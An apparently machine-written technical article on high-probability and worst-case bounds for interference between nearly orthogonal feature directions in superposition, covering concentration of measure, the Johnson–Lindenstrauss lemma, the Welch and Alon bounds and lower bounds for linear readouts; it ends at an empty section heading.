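# High-probability bounds on interference between nearly orthogonal feature directions in neural networks

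## Features, feature directions and interference

In a neural network, interference is the part of a reading of one feature that comes from other features. It arises because a layer appears to represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions, so the properties have to share dimensions. A high-probability bound on interference guarantees that the resulting error stays below a stated size, except with a small, stated probability. The alternative, a bound on the worst possible error, is often larger than the signal and is then of little use.

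A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, one per layer. Each list is that layer's activation vector, a point in a d-dimensional space, where d is usually in the thousands for a language model. Researchers who study trained networks tend to describe activation vectors in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents by a number, such as whether the text is in French. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define a feature as a function from texts to numbers. Under this definition, features exist independently of any network, and one can ask which ones a particular network represents and how well.

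### The linear feature model

The standard model assumes that the activation vector h is a sum of contributions from features. Feature i has a feature direction wᵢ, a vector of d numbers, and contributes xᵢwᵢ when its value on an input is xᵢ. The dictionary W is the matrix whose m columns are the feature directions. In matrix form, h = Wx, where x is the vector of feature values. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses the same equation and also requires that no value is negative and that only a few are nonzero on any one input.

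Much of the support for this picture is empirical. In a well-known example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" gives the vector for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites this example among its motivations. The picture is also incomplete. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes quantities in language models that vary along curves and concepts that span several dimensions, but leaves open how common these are.

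To estimate the value of feature i, take the inner product of its direction with the activation vector: multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. This estimate is the readout rᵢ. If every feature direction has length 1, the readout follows in two lines:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₘwₘ

rᵢ = ⟨wᵢ, h⟩ = xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩

The readout is the true value xᵢ plus interference, which is a sum over the other features. Each term in the sum is another feature's value times its overlap with feature i, the inner product of the two feature directions. Inactive features have value zero, so they contribute nothing. The other terms can raise or lower the readout, depending on their sign.

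If all the directions were mutually orthogonal, every overlap would be zero and there would be no interference. But a d-dimensional space holds at most d mutually orthogonal directions, so when m is larger than d, some overlaps must be nonzero and the network's features are in superposition. The overlaps can still be small, because by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma a high-dimensional space contains exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions.

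### Three features in a plane

The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions, represented by unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another: w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) and w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2). Each pair has inner product −1/2. The table shows the readouts for a few inputs before and after a ReLU, a standard component of neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

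| Feature values | Activation vector | Readouts | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the readout of each inactive feature is −1/2. This is all interference, and the ReLU sets it to zero, so the recovery is exact. When two features are active at full strength, each has a readout of 1/2 instead of 1, because each subtracts half of its value from the other. The inactive feature has a readout of −1, because each active feature contributes −1/2. If one active feature is much weaker than the other, as in the third row, the ReLU sets the weaker feature's readout to zero. When all three features are equally active, they cancel, and the activation vector is the same as for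 an empty input.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same triangle with red, green and blue as the three features. A dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) has the same activation vector as a salmon pink with values (1, 2/3, 2/3). But if at most two of the three colours may be active, the vector determines the colour uniquely. So in the second row of the table, a better procedure could recover both values from the activation vector, and the error comes from using inner products to read them. Garg and colleagues therefore distinguish features that are *linearly represented*, meaning that they add up as in the model, from features that are also *linearly accessible*, meaning that inner products recover them accurately. Linear access matters because a single neuron in the next layer can compute an inner product in one step.

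### Why sparsity helps

The triangle works well when one feature is active and badly when three are. More generally, superposition helps only if features are sparse, meaning that most of them are inactive on most inputs.

Elhage and colleagues showed this in 2022 with networks small enough to inspect completely. Their toy models received artificial features, each of which was zero with some probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the features into fewer dimensions and then recover them with inner products, an added constant and a ReLU. One experiment used five features of varying importance and two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network represented four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions.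 At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never represented more features than they had dimensions.

A calculation by Shi and colleagues explains the pattern. In it, two features x₁ and x₂ share a single dimension, with directions 1 and −1, and each is independently active with value 1 with probability p. The activation is x₁ − x₂. Applying a ReLU to the activation recovers the first feature, and applying a ReLU to its negative recovers the second, except when both features are active and cancel. This happens with probability p² and makes both outputs wrong, so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing only one feature and always guessing zero for the other gives an expected squared error of p. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a smaller error whenever p is below 1/2, and the error is fifty times smaller when p is 1%.

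*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes the same effect by splitting interference into two kinds. *Alternating interference* occurs when one feature is active and the other is not, and the active feature must not register as the inactive one. *Simultaneous interference* occurs when both are active. If features are independent and each is active with probability p, the chance of alternating interference shrinks in proportion to p and that of simultaneous interference in proportion to p². As features become rarer, most of the remaining interference is therefore alternating, which a ReLU can remove.

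In the triangle, the ReLU alone could remove interference from inactive features because all the overlaps were negative. Removing small positive interference also requires subtracting a constant first. Suppose the interference on every readout is at most ε in size, and no feature value is negative. If we subtract ε from each readout and then apply the ReLU, every inactive feature comes out as exactly zero, and every active feature comes out at most 2ε too low. A network can do the subtraction with a negative bias, a constant added before the ReLU, and the toy models of 2022 did learn negative biases at high sparsity. Edmonds (2024) notes in *Random Superposition* that if features take only the values 0 and 1, any interference below 1/2 is harmless, because a threshold at 1/2 recovers every feature exactly.

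All of this depends on the interference staying below ε. Elhage and colleagues left open how many features a network should be expected to store in superposition, and hoped for tighter limits than those they could borrow from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) reported in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that the AI company Anthropic was training dictionaries with tens of millions of features, and worried that it would ultimately need billions.

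### The size of the sum

Some notation, for use throughout. The activation space has d dimensions, the dictionary has m features, and at most k features are active on any one input. The set of active features is the input's support. The tolerance ε is the largest error in a readout that one is willing to accept, and the failure probability δ is the chance that a guarantee does not hold. The coherence μ is the largest overlap, ignoring sign, between two different feature directions. (Readers who turn to the original papers should watch the letters. Elhage and colleagues write n for the number of features and m for the number of dimensions, while Shi and colleagues write d for features and m for dimensions.)

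When k features are active with values no larger than 1, the readout of an inactive feature contains k interference terms, and the readout of an active one contains k − 1, since a feature does not interfere with itself. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) treats the two cases separately because interference can make an inactive feature look active or hide an active one. In either case, no term is larger than μ, so the total is at most kμ. It reaches kμ only if every overlap is as large as possible and all the terms have the same sign.

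If the signs are mixed, most of the sum cancels. Suppose each of the k terms is +μ or −μ with equal probability, independently of the rest. The sum is then a random walk of k steps with mean zero and variance kμ², so its typical size is √k·μ. Edmonds puts the chance of exceeding c times √k·μ at about e^(−c²/2), which is roughly 1 in 3,000 for c = 4.

High-probability bounds are useful because typical interference is about √k·μ, well below the worst-case bound of kμ. For μ = 1/64 and k = 100, the worst-case bound is 100/64, or about 1.6. This exceeds the value of a fully active feature, so the bound can't rule out an inactive feature reading as fully active. With mixed signs, the typical interference is 10/64, or about 0.16, which a threshold of 1/2 usually filters out. The probability that all 100 terms agree in sign by chance is about one in 6 × 10²⁹. A bound that holds for all m readouts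 at once must be somewhat larger than the typical interference in one readout, by a factor that grows like √(log m).

### Where the probability comes from

A trained network has one particular dictionary, so the overlap between two of its directions has a fixed sign. A probability bound on interference requires something to be random, which could be the feature directions, the set of active features, or their values.

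Vompa fixes the input and its support first, then draws the dictionary of directions at random. For any one input, almost every dictionary gives small interference, but this does not show that a single dictionary works for every input. Edmonds points out that once the dictionary W is fixed, some inputs bring back the full kμ interference, and they are not hard to construct. Among millions of random directions, about half have a positive overlap with wᵢ. Activating k of these together, preferably those with the largest overlaps, gives every interference term the same sign.

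When the support is random, the inputs vary over a fixed dictionary. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study a model in which each feature is active independently with probability p, and a worst-case model that allows any input with at most k active features. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) randomises both the directions and the support, drawing them independently, and gets interference of order √(k/d). This is again √k·μ, with μ taken to be 1/√d, the typical overlap between two random directions.

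When the directions and the support are both fixed, random feature values help only if they can be negative. A value that is equally likely to be positive or negative gives its term a random sign, so the terms cancel as before. If values are never negative, each term has the sign of its overlap, and terms whose overlaps all have the same sign cannot cancel, whatever their magnitudes.

The statement "the interference is below 0.2 with probability 99%" is meaningful only if it specifies what is random. It could mean that the bound holds for 99% of dictionaries, or for 99% of inputs to one dictionary, and either can be true without the other. The claim about inputs no longer applies when someone chooses the inputs deliberately. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that negative biases suppress interference only while the total interference stays bounded,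 and that an attacker can exploit the overlaps between feature directions to activate features that should be off. Ordinary data can also depart from the random model. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), interference behaves like noise when features are sparse and weakly correlated, but interference among correlated features can align with the signal and reinforce it.

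Interference matters to people who want proofs about networks because a proof usually has to cover the worst case, and small errors that roughly average out to zero are hard to bound at their worst. Jason Gross, who works on such proofs, explained this in an interview with Filan (2025), *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) sought proofs much shorter than a check of every input. It found that the build-up of these patternless errors was a key obstacle and suggested that guarantees for the typical case might be a way around it.

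## How many nearly orthogonal directions fit in a space

A dictionary with more than d feature directions cannot have a coherence μ of zero, but if overlaps up to a small fixed size t are acceptable, the number of directions can grow exponentially with d. Random directions achieve this growth, and upper bounds from linear algebra show that other arrangements can improve on them only modestly.

### Two random directions

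If two unit vectors w₁ and w₂ are drawn independently, with every direction in d-dimensional space equally likely, their overlap ⟨w₁, w₂⟩ has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. Rotating both vectors together does not change their overlap, so we can assume w₁ points along the first axis. The overlap is then the first coordinate of w₂, which has mean zero because its distribution is symmetric about zero. The squares of the d coordinates of w₂ add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have equal expected values, so each expected square is 1/d. The variance of the overlap is therefore also 1/d, because its mean is zero.

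In three dimensions, the overlap between two random unit vectors is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, a fact that goes back to Archimedes. So 90% of pairs have an overlap larger than 0.1 in absolute value. In 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, and an overlap of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from the mean. Klartag (2025) derives the exact distribution in *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets*. In d dimensions, the overlap multiplied by √d has a density proportional to (1 − x²/d)^((d−3)/2), which approaches the bell curve e^(−x²/2) as d grows.

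If w₁ is the north pole, almost all of the sphere lies within a few multiples of 1/√d of the equator, and the same is true for any other choice of pole. This is an instance of concentration of measure. More generally, if a region covers at least half of the sphere, the fraction of the sphere farther than a small distance ε from that region is at most C·e^(−cε²d), where C and c are constants that do not depend on d.

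For interference, we need a bound on the chance of an unusually large overlap. A short proof appears in *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry* by Keith Ball. The unit vectors whose overlap with w₁ is at least t form a cap around w₁. The cap's share of the sphere equals the share of the solid ball taken up by the cone that joins the cap to the centre. If t is at most 1/√2, this cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − t²). Volume in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of the radius, so the cone's share is at most (1 − t²)^(d/2), which is at most e^(−dt²/2). Adding the cap on the opposite side, for overlaps below −t, gives

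P(|⟨w₁, w₂⟩| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−dt²/2)

For t = 0.1, the bound is about 4% in 768 dimensions and less than 3 in a billion in 4,096 dimensions.

### All pairs at once

A dictionary with m directions has m(m − 1)/2 pairs. By the union bound, the probability that at least one pair has an overlap of t or more is at most the number of pairs times the bound for one pair, which is less than m²e^(−dt²/2). If m²e^(−dt²/2) is at most 1, a random draw has some chance of keeping every overlap below t, so such a set of m directions exists. Solving for m shows that e^(dt²/4) directions fit, rounded down to a whole number. The table gives this number for d = 4,096.

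| Every overlap below | Directions guaranteed to fit |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12 |
| 0.10 | 28,000 |
| 0.125 | 8.9 million |
| 0.15 | 10 billion |
| 0.20 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |

The number in the first row is far below the 4,096 directions that fit with no overlap. The argument becomes useful only when t is several times the typical overlap of 0.016. Beyond that point, the number rises very quickly with t, and doubling the dimension squares the number for a given t.

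For a random draw to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, and not merely to have some chance of success, t must be slightly larger:

t = √((4 ln m + 2 ln(1/δ)) / d)

The bound depends on the number of features m and the failure probability δ only through their logarithms, so multiplying m by a thousand or making δ much smaller changes it only slightly.

The bound for directions drawn uniformly from the sphere also holds for vectors with random signs. The proof in *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (2026) sets each coordinate to +1/√d or −1/√d by a fair coin toss. The overlap of two such vectors is a sum of d independent terms, each +1/d or −1/d. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent bounded terms, then gives 2e^(−dt²/2). *Optimal universal sets for submodular functions* (2026) uses the same construction and notes that a greedy algorithm can carry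 it out without randomness.

That paper also has a variant in which no coordinate is negative, so every overlap lies between 0 and t. Such a dictionary has low coherence, but its interference terms can't cancel when feature values are non-negative. A small μ alone therefore does not make interference behave like a random walk.

### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Discussions of superposition often justify the exponential count by citing the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which is about distances. Freksen (2021), in *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms*, states it as follows, with the letters changed to match those used here. For every ε between 0 and 1 and every finite set X of points in N-dimensional space, there is a map f from X into d-dimensional space, with d of order ln|X|/ε², such that every pair of points x and y in X satisfies

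(1 − ε)‖x − y‖² ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖x − y‖²

Here |X| is the number of points. The original dimension N has no effect on the d that is needed.

The proof again combines a bound for a single vector with a union bound, this time over pairs of points. Johnson and Lindenstrauss projected the points onto d random orthogonal axes and multiplied the result by √(N/d). If d is of order ln(1/δ)/ε², this keeps the squared length of any one vector within a factor of 1 ± ε, except with probability δ. Applying this bound with δ = 1/|X|² to the difference x − y for every pair shows that the map keeps all the squared distances within the same factor with probability above one half.

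To get from distances to inner products, suppose that f is linear, as the random projection is, and that X contains the negative of each of its points. For unit vectors x and y,

4⟨f(x), f(y)⟩ = ‖f(x) + f(y)‖² − ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²

≤ (1 + ε)‖x + y‖² − (1 − ε)‖x − y‖²

= 4⟨x, y⟩ + ε(‖x + y‖² + ‖x − y‖²)

= 4⟨x, y⟩ + 4ε

The last step holds because ‖x + y‖² + ‖x − y‖² = 4 for any unit vectors x and y. The same steps with the inequalities reversed give a matching lower bound, so the map changes each inner product by at most ε.

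Now let X consist of m mutually orthogonal unit vectors in m dimensions, together with their negatives. The map sends the m vectors into d dimensions. Their images have pairwise inner products of at most ε in absolute value and squared lengths within ε of 1. Rescaling the images to length 1 leaves every overlap at most ε/(1 − ε). So m nearly orthogonal directions fit in a number of dimensions of order ln m/ε², the same growth as before.

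The lemma applies to pairs of points in X, but interference is a sum over many features. When k features are active, the activation vector is a combination of k feature directions and is not itself one of the points in X. The pairwise guarantee therefore only limits a readout's error to the sum of k errors of size at most ε, which is the worst-case bound of kε again.

The lemma is also only a sufficient condition, and a poor guide to how many directions fit. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors in a few specific large dimensions* (Luisto, 2025) applies a common version of it to 768 dimensions, the width of several small language models. For overlaps up to about 1/3, this version guarantees just 13 directions, although 768 fit with no overlap. The direct union bound for random directions guarantees 1.8 billion at the same overlap. The lemma's guarantee is so much weaker because it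 has to preserve the distances within an arbitrary set of points, which is harder than finding one suitable set of directions.

### The Welch bound

Comparing areas gives an upper limit on the number of directions, but the limit can be far too high. Nearly orthogonal directions are far apart on the sphere, so one can draw a cap around each without the caps touching. The number of caps is then at most the sphere's area divided by the area of one cap. For 768 dimensions and overlaps up to 0.1, Luisto calculates a limit of about 10¹³⁴ directions. For an overlap of exactly zero, the method still gives about 10¹¹⁶, although the true maximum is 768. The limit is so high because separate caps leave most of a high-dimensional sphere uncovered.

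Linear algebra gives much better limits. The Gram matrix G = WᵀW is the m × m table of inner products between feature directions. It has ones on its diagonal and the overlaps everywhere else, and its rank is at most d because the directions live in d dimensions. The eigenvalues of G add up to the sum of its diagonal, which is m. At most d of them are nonzero, so the sum of their squares is at least m²/d, the value it takes when d eigenvalues all equal m/d. The sum of the squared eigenvalues also equals the sum of the squares of all the entries in the table. The diagonal contributes m to that sum, and the m(m − 1) overlaps contribute the rest. The average squared overlap must therefore be at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), and since the largest overlap is no smaller than the average,

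μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

This is the Welch bound. Its derivation first bounds the root-mean-square overlap, so the result limits the typical overlap in a dictionary as well as the largest.

Strohmer and Heath's *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication* gives two conditions for a dictionary to attain the bound. First, the d nonzero eigenvalues must all equal m/d. This makes the dictionary a tight frame, meaning that WWᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the directions cover the space evenly. Second, all the overlaps must have the same absolute value, which makes the tight frame equiangular. For example, the three directions at 120 degrees in the plane attain the bound, which is 1/2 for m = 3 and d = 2, because every overlap is −1/2.

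The pentagon that appeared in the toy models of 2022 is tight but not equiangular. For five directions in the plane, the bound is 0.61. The pentagon's root-mean-square overlap equals the bound, but its largest overlap is 0.81. No five directions in the plane can attain the bound, because that requires an equiangular tight frame, and a real one in d dimensions has at most d(d + 1)/2 members, or three in the plane. Such a frame does not always exist even for fewer directions than this limit. Five directions in three dimensions would need overlaps of 1/√6, or 0.41, but according to Strohmer and Heath the lowest possible coherence is 1/√5, or 0.45.

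For overlaps smaller than 1/√d, the argument severely limits the number of directions. *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (Chawin and Haviv, 2025) notes that if no overlap exceeds 1/√(2d), there are fewer than 2d directions. In 4,096 dimensions, a coherence of 0.011 allows fewer than 8,192 directions, but a coherence of 1/64, or 0.016, allows 8,192. One such set consists of the 4,096 coordinate axes and the columns of a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s with mutually orthogonal columns, with each column divided by 64.

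Above 1/√d, the Welch bound gives no limit on the number of directions. The right-hand side stays below 1/√d however large m becomes.

### Alon's rank bound

A theorem of Noga Alon covers these larger overlaps. Alon, in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, considers any m × m matrix with ones on the diagonal and all other entries at most ε in size, where ε is at least 1/√m and below 1/2. Its rank d must satisfy

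d ≥ c · ln m / (ε² ln(1/ε))

for some positive constant c that does not depend on m, d or ε.

The exact m × m identity matrix has rank m, but an approximation with an error of up to ε in each off-diagonal entry can have a far lower rank. The union bound showed that a rank of about 4 ln m/ε² is enough, and Alon's bound shows that the rank cannot be much lower. The two expressions differ by a constant and by the factor ln(1/ε), which is only 2.3 when ε is 0.1. Solving Alon's bound for m shows that at most e^(C·d·ε²·ln(1/ε)) directions fit, where C is another constant, so for a fixed ε the number of features can grow exponentially with d but no faster.

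The proof extends the eigenvalue argument by raising every entry of the matrix to the power p. The ones on the diagonal stay the same, while the other entries shrink to at most ε^p. The proof then keeps only about 1/ε^(2p) rows and the matching columns, with p chosen so that this number is at most m. The off-diagonal entries are now small enough for the eigenvalue argument to show that the rank is at least half the number of rows kept. But raising the entries of a rank-d matrix to the power p gives a matrix of rank at most (d+p−1 choose p), the number of ways to choose p items from d kinds with repetition. So d must be large enough for this bound to be at least half the number of rows kept.

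Alon also uses the theorem to show that the dimension in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma is nearly the smallest possible, even when all the points are equally far apart. Since the constant c is unspecified, the theorem gives the rate of growth but no numerical cap for a particular network. It does not require the matrix to be symmetric, so it also applies when a network uses different vectors to read features than to write them. Garg and colleagues use the theorem to derive their limit on linear readouts.

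### A million directions in 4,096 dimensions

With d = 4,096 dimensions and m = 1,000,000 features, there are about 244 features per dimension and 500 billion pairs. The table compares the overlaps of random directions with the Welch bound.

| Quantity | Size |
|---|---|
| Welch bound on the coherence of any dictionary | 0.0156 |
| Typical overlap between two random directions | 0.0156 |
| Largest overlap of one given direction with any other | about 0.08 |
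| Largest overlap among all pairs, estimated from the union bound | about 0.12 |
| Level that no pair exceeds, with probability 99% | 0.126 |

The estimate of 0.12 is √(4 ln m/d), the overlap at which the union bound reaches 1. It is slightly too high, because the union bound overstates the chance of a large overlap. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) derived the limiting distribution of the largest overlap in a random set in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*. Their formula gives about 0.11 here, so the simple estimate is off by less than 10%.

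The largest overlap is seven or eight times the typical one because there are so many pairs. An overlap seven standard deviations from the mean is extremely unlikely for any one pair, but among 500 billion pairs it should occur about once. Only about one pair in 700 has an overlap above even 0.05.

This gap greatly raises the worst-case bound on interference. The example in the previous section used μ = 1/64 and k = 100 active features, which gave a worst-case bound of 1.6 and typical interference of 0.16. But a coherence of 1/64 is essentially the Welch bound, which a million random directions do not reach. With μ = 0.11, the worst-case bound kμ rises to 11. Typical interference remains 0.16 because it depends on the root-mean-square overlap, which is still 1/64.

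A probabilistic bound can lose most of this advantage if it uses only the dictionary's coherence μ, the size of the largest overlap. Treating every overlap as having size μ and a random sign gives √k·μ = 1.1, which is still more than the value of a fully active feature. A useful bound has to account for most overlaps being far smaller than μ, for example by summing the squares of the actual overlaps.

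A better arrangement of the directions could reduce the coherence substantially, perhaps to a small fraction of 0.11, but it would barely change the typical overlap, because the root-mean-square overlap of random directions is already within 0.3% of the minimum for any dictionary with these values of d and m. Overlaps in trained networks can be larger, and the token embeddings that Luisto measured in several language models overlap far more than random vectors would.

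## Bounds that hold for every sparse input

A guarantee for every k-sparse input has to cover every set of up to k active features, including the set that causes the most interference. If a network reads each feature with a single inner product, the number of dimensions needed for this guarantee grows roughly as k².

### From coherence to dimensions

Since interference is at most kμ when no value exceeds 1 in size, a dictionary with a coherence of at most ε/k keeps every readout within ε of the true value. To see how many dimensions this takes, set the overlap t equal to ε/k in the union bound for random directions and solve for d:

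d = k²(4 ln m + 2 ln(1/δ)) / ε²

With this many dimensions, a randomly drawn dictionary has coherence below ε/k with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee then holds for every k-sparse input, so chance affects only the draw of the dictionary. Garg and colleagues summarise the required dimension d as order k² log m for a fixed tolerance ε.

The number of dimensions the argument requires grows with the square of k, the number of active features. For a million features and a tolerance of 1/2, the largest at which a threshold can still separate values of 0 and 1, it requires about 221k² dimensions, even if a random draw needs only some chance of success. In 4,096 dimensions, that allows at most four active features. Ten active features would require 22,000 dimensions, and a hundred would require 2.2 million, which is more than enough to give every feature a dimension of its own.

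When m is at least 2d, this argument requires at least k²/(2ε²) dimensions for any dictionary, because it needs kμ below ε and the Welch bound makes μ at least 1/√(2d). As Shi and colleagues point out, this limits only what one can prove from coherence. Some other linear readout might still do better.

### The lower bound

Garg and colleagues showed that no linear readout does much better. They let the readout of feature i use any vector bᵢ in place of the feature direction wᵢ. If some choice of feature directions and readout vectors keeps every error below ε on every k-sparse input, then

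d ≥ c · (k² / log k) · log(m/k)

where c is a positive constant that depends only on ε. The theorem requires ε to be larger than k^(3/2)·√(5/m). For a million features and a tolerance of 1/2, this means at most 36 active features.

Suppose, for contradiction, that d is smaller than the bound. Let M be the m × m table whose entry in row i and column j is ⟨bᵢ, wⱼ⟩, the amount that feature j adds to the readout of feature i when feature j is active with value 1. When only feature i is active, its readout must be within ε of 1, so every diagonal entry of M is close to 1. When k other features are active instead, the readout of feature i is the sum of k off-diagonal entries from row i, and this sum must be smaller than ε in size. Call an off-diagonal entry large if it exceeds ε/k in size. It is then enough to find k large entries with the same sign in one row, because their sum would exceed ε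 in size.

Since M has rank at most d, Alon's bound implies that M has a large entry somewhere if d is too small. (Dividing each row by its diagonal entry handles diagonals that are not exactly 1.) The proof needs more than one large entry, but the same reasoning works for any subset of the features, because the corresponding submatrix of M also has rank at most d. Garg and colleagues apply it to every set of r = m/(4k + 1) features and conclude that each set contains at least one pair with a large entry. This step produces all three factors in the theorem. Alon's bound has the logarithm of the number of features in the set as its numerator, which gives log(m/k). It divides this by the square of the entry size ε/k, which gives k², and by the logarithm of k/ε, which gives log k.

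We draw a graph with one point for each feature and join two points if either of their two entries in M is large. Any r points have at least one line among them. By Turán's theorem, the number of lines under this condition is smallest when the points are divided into r − 1 equal groups and every pair within a group is joined. Each group would then have about 4k + 1 points and each point about 4k lines, so our graph has at least 2km lines. Each line stands for at least one large entry, so at least one of the m rows of M contains at least 2k large entries.

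By the pigeonhole principle, at least k of these 2k entries have the same sign. Activating the k corresponding features with value 1 moves the readout of feature i by more than k · ε/k = ε, although feature i is inactive. This contradicts the guarantee.

All the inputs in this proof have values of 0 or 1, so requiring features to be non-negative or binary does not reduce the width needed. For a fixed tolerance, the upper and lower bounds differ by a constant factor and a further factor of about log k. As in Alon's theorem, the constant c is unspecified, so the lower bound can't be used to calculate a minimum width for a particular network.

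### Why extra freedom in the readout does not help

When features have separate readout vectors, accurate reading does not require the feature directions to be nearly orthogonal to one another. It only requires each readout vector to be nearly orthogonal to the directions of the other features. Garg and colleagues give an example built from nearly orthogonal unit vectors c₁, …, cₘ, u and v, with feature directions wᵢ = cᵢ + λu and readout vectors bᵢ = cᵢ + λv for some number λ. If λ = 3, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9, and so do any two readout vectors, while a feature's direction and its own readout vector have a cosine of only about 0.1. Yet ⟨bᵢ, wᵢ⟩ is still close to 1 and ⟨bᵢ, wⱼ⟩ is close to 0 for j ≠ i, because λu and λv are nearly orthogonal to each other and to every cᵢ.

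The bound therefore can't be proved by looking for similar feature directions, because this dictionary works even though all its directions are similar. The proof above uses only the rank of M, which is at most d for any choice of the two sets of vectors. If all the vectors have length 1 and ε is small, each readout vector must point almost exactly along its feature's direction.

Separate readout vectors can greatly reduce the average error, but not in a way that helps here. Shi and colleagues consider m features in d dimensions whose values are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and whose directions form a tight frame. The best linear readout then has an expected squared error m/d times smaller than that of the readout that uses the feature directions themselves. But its readout vectors are just the feature directions multiplied by d/m, so the average error falls because every estimate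 is close to zero. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the readout of a feature that is active on its own is 0.4% of its true value.

A network layer also adds a bias and applies an activation function such as the ReLU. Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for such a layer, even if it only has to tell active features from inactive ones, all values are 0 or 1, and k is below √m. Because the activation function never decreases, its output is positive exactly when ⟨bᵢ, h⟩ exceeds a threshold set by the bias and the activation function.

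No threshold works if d is too small. We can scale each bᵢ so that ⟨bᵢ, wᵢ⟩ = 1. The readout of feature i is then 0 when nothing is active and 1 when only feature i is active, so the threshold must lie between 0 and 1. By the argument in the previous proof, some row i of M has k entries that share a sign and are larger than 1/(k − 1) in absolute value. If they are positive, activating the k corresponding features raises the readout of the inactive feature i above 1. If they are negative, activating k − 1 of those features together with feature i lowers its readout below 0. In both cases the readout is on the wrong side of the threshold.

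### An exact test for a given dictionary

The bounds so far describe the best possible dictionary. For one particular dictionary W, Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a test that gives the exact number of active features it tolerates. They consider features with values 0 and 1 and a layer that computes ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The dictionary tolerates k active features if some bias vector b gives every active feature a positive output and every inactive feature an output of zero, on every input with at most k active features. This is possible exactly when each feature i satisfies

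(sum of its k largest positive overlaps) + (sum of its k − 1 largest negative overlaps, ignoring sign) < ‖wᵢ‖²

For unit vectors, the right-hand side of the inequality is 1. The readout of an inactive feature is largest when the k features with the largest positive overlaps are active, and the bias has to cancel the sum of those overlaps. The readout of an active feature is smallest when the k − 1 other active features are those with the most negative overlaps, and it has to stay positive after the layer adds the bias. A single bias can meet both conditions exactly when the inequality holds.

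For the three directions at 120 degrees, every overlap is −1/2. The left-hand side is 1/2 for k = 2 and 1 for k = 3, so the dictionary tolerates two active features. In the pentagon, each direction has two overlaps of 0.31 and two of −0.81. The left-hand side is 1.43 for k = 2, so the pentagon tolerates only one active feature.

The test uses only the overlaps between pairs of features, sorted within each row of the overlap matrix. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, computing the overlaps takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ multiplications, whereas checking every possible set of ten active features would involve about 3 × 10⁵³ sets. Ivanitskiy and colleagues contrast the test with the null space property, the corresponding condition in compressed sensing, which is difficult to verify for a given dictionary.

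They also relate the test to the classical idea of strict diagonal dominance, which requires each diagonal entry of a matrix to be larger in absolute value than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Let k′ be the largest k for which the Gram matrix of every set of k features has this property. For unit vectors, this means that the k′ − 1 largest overlaps of any feature, ignoring sign, add up to less than 1. This sum is never larger than the bound from coherence, and it is smaller when few overlaps are as large as μ. (In compressed sensing, the largest such sum over all features is Tropp's Babel function.) The number of active features that the dictionary tolerates is between k′/2, rounded down, and k′.

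For a dictionary with independent normally distributed entries and m ≥ d ≥ 100, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 90%,

½·√(d / ln(40m²)) ≤ k′ ≤ (3/2)·√(5d)

where the left side is rounded down and the right side up. So k′ is of order √d, up to a logarithmic factor. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the theorem places k′ between 5 and 215. The truth is near the lower end: a rough calculation from the largest overlaps puts k′ at about 12, and the number of active features tolerated at about 6. Because the test is exact, this small number is not the result of a loose proof. With seven active features, there should be real inputs on which every choice of bias fails.

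Equiangular tight frames do better because they have no unusually large overlaps. For these frames, k′ is 1/μ rounded up. A frame with more than d + 1 directions tolerates exactly k′/2 active features, rounded down. The half arises because nearly every feature has enough positive and negative overlaps for the worst inputs to combine both. A frame of a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, if one exists, would tolerate 32 active features.

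Individual inputs can be much easier to recover than the worst one. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate their model with an equiangular tight frame of 50 directions in 25 dimensions. Their theorem guarantees recovery for up to three active features, but their example input has six, and a threshold of 6/7 recovers all of them.

### Choosing active features against one readout
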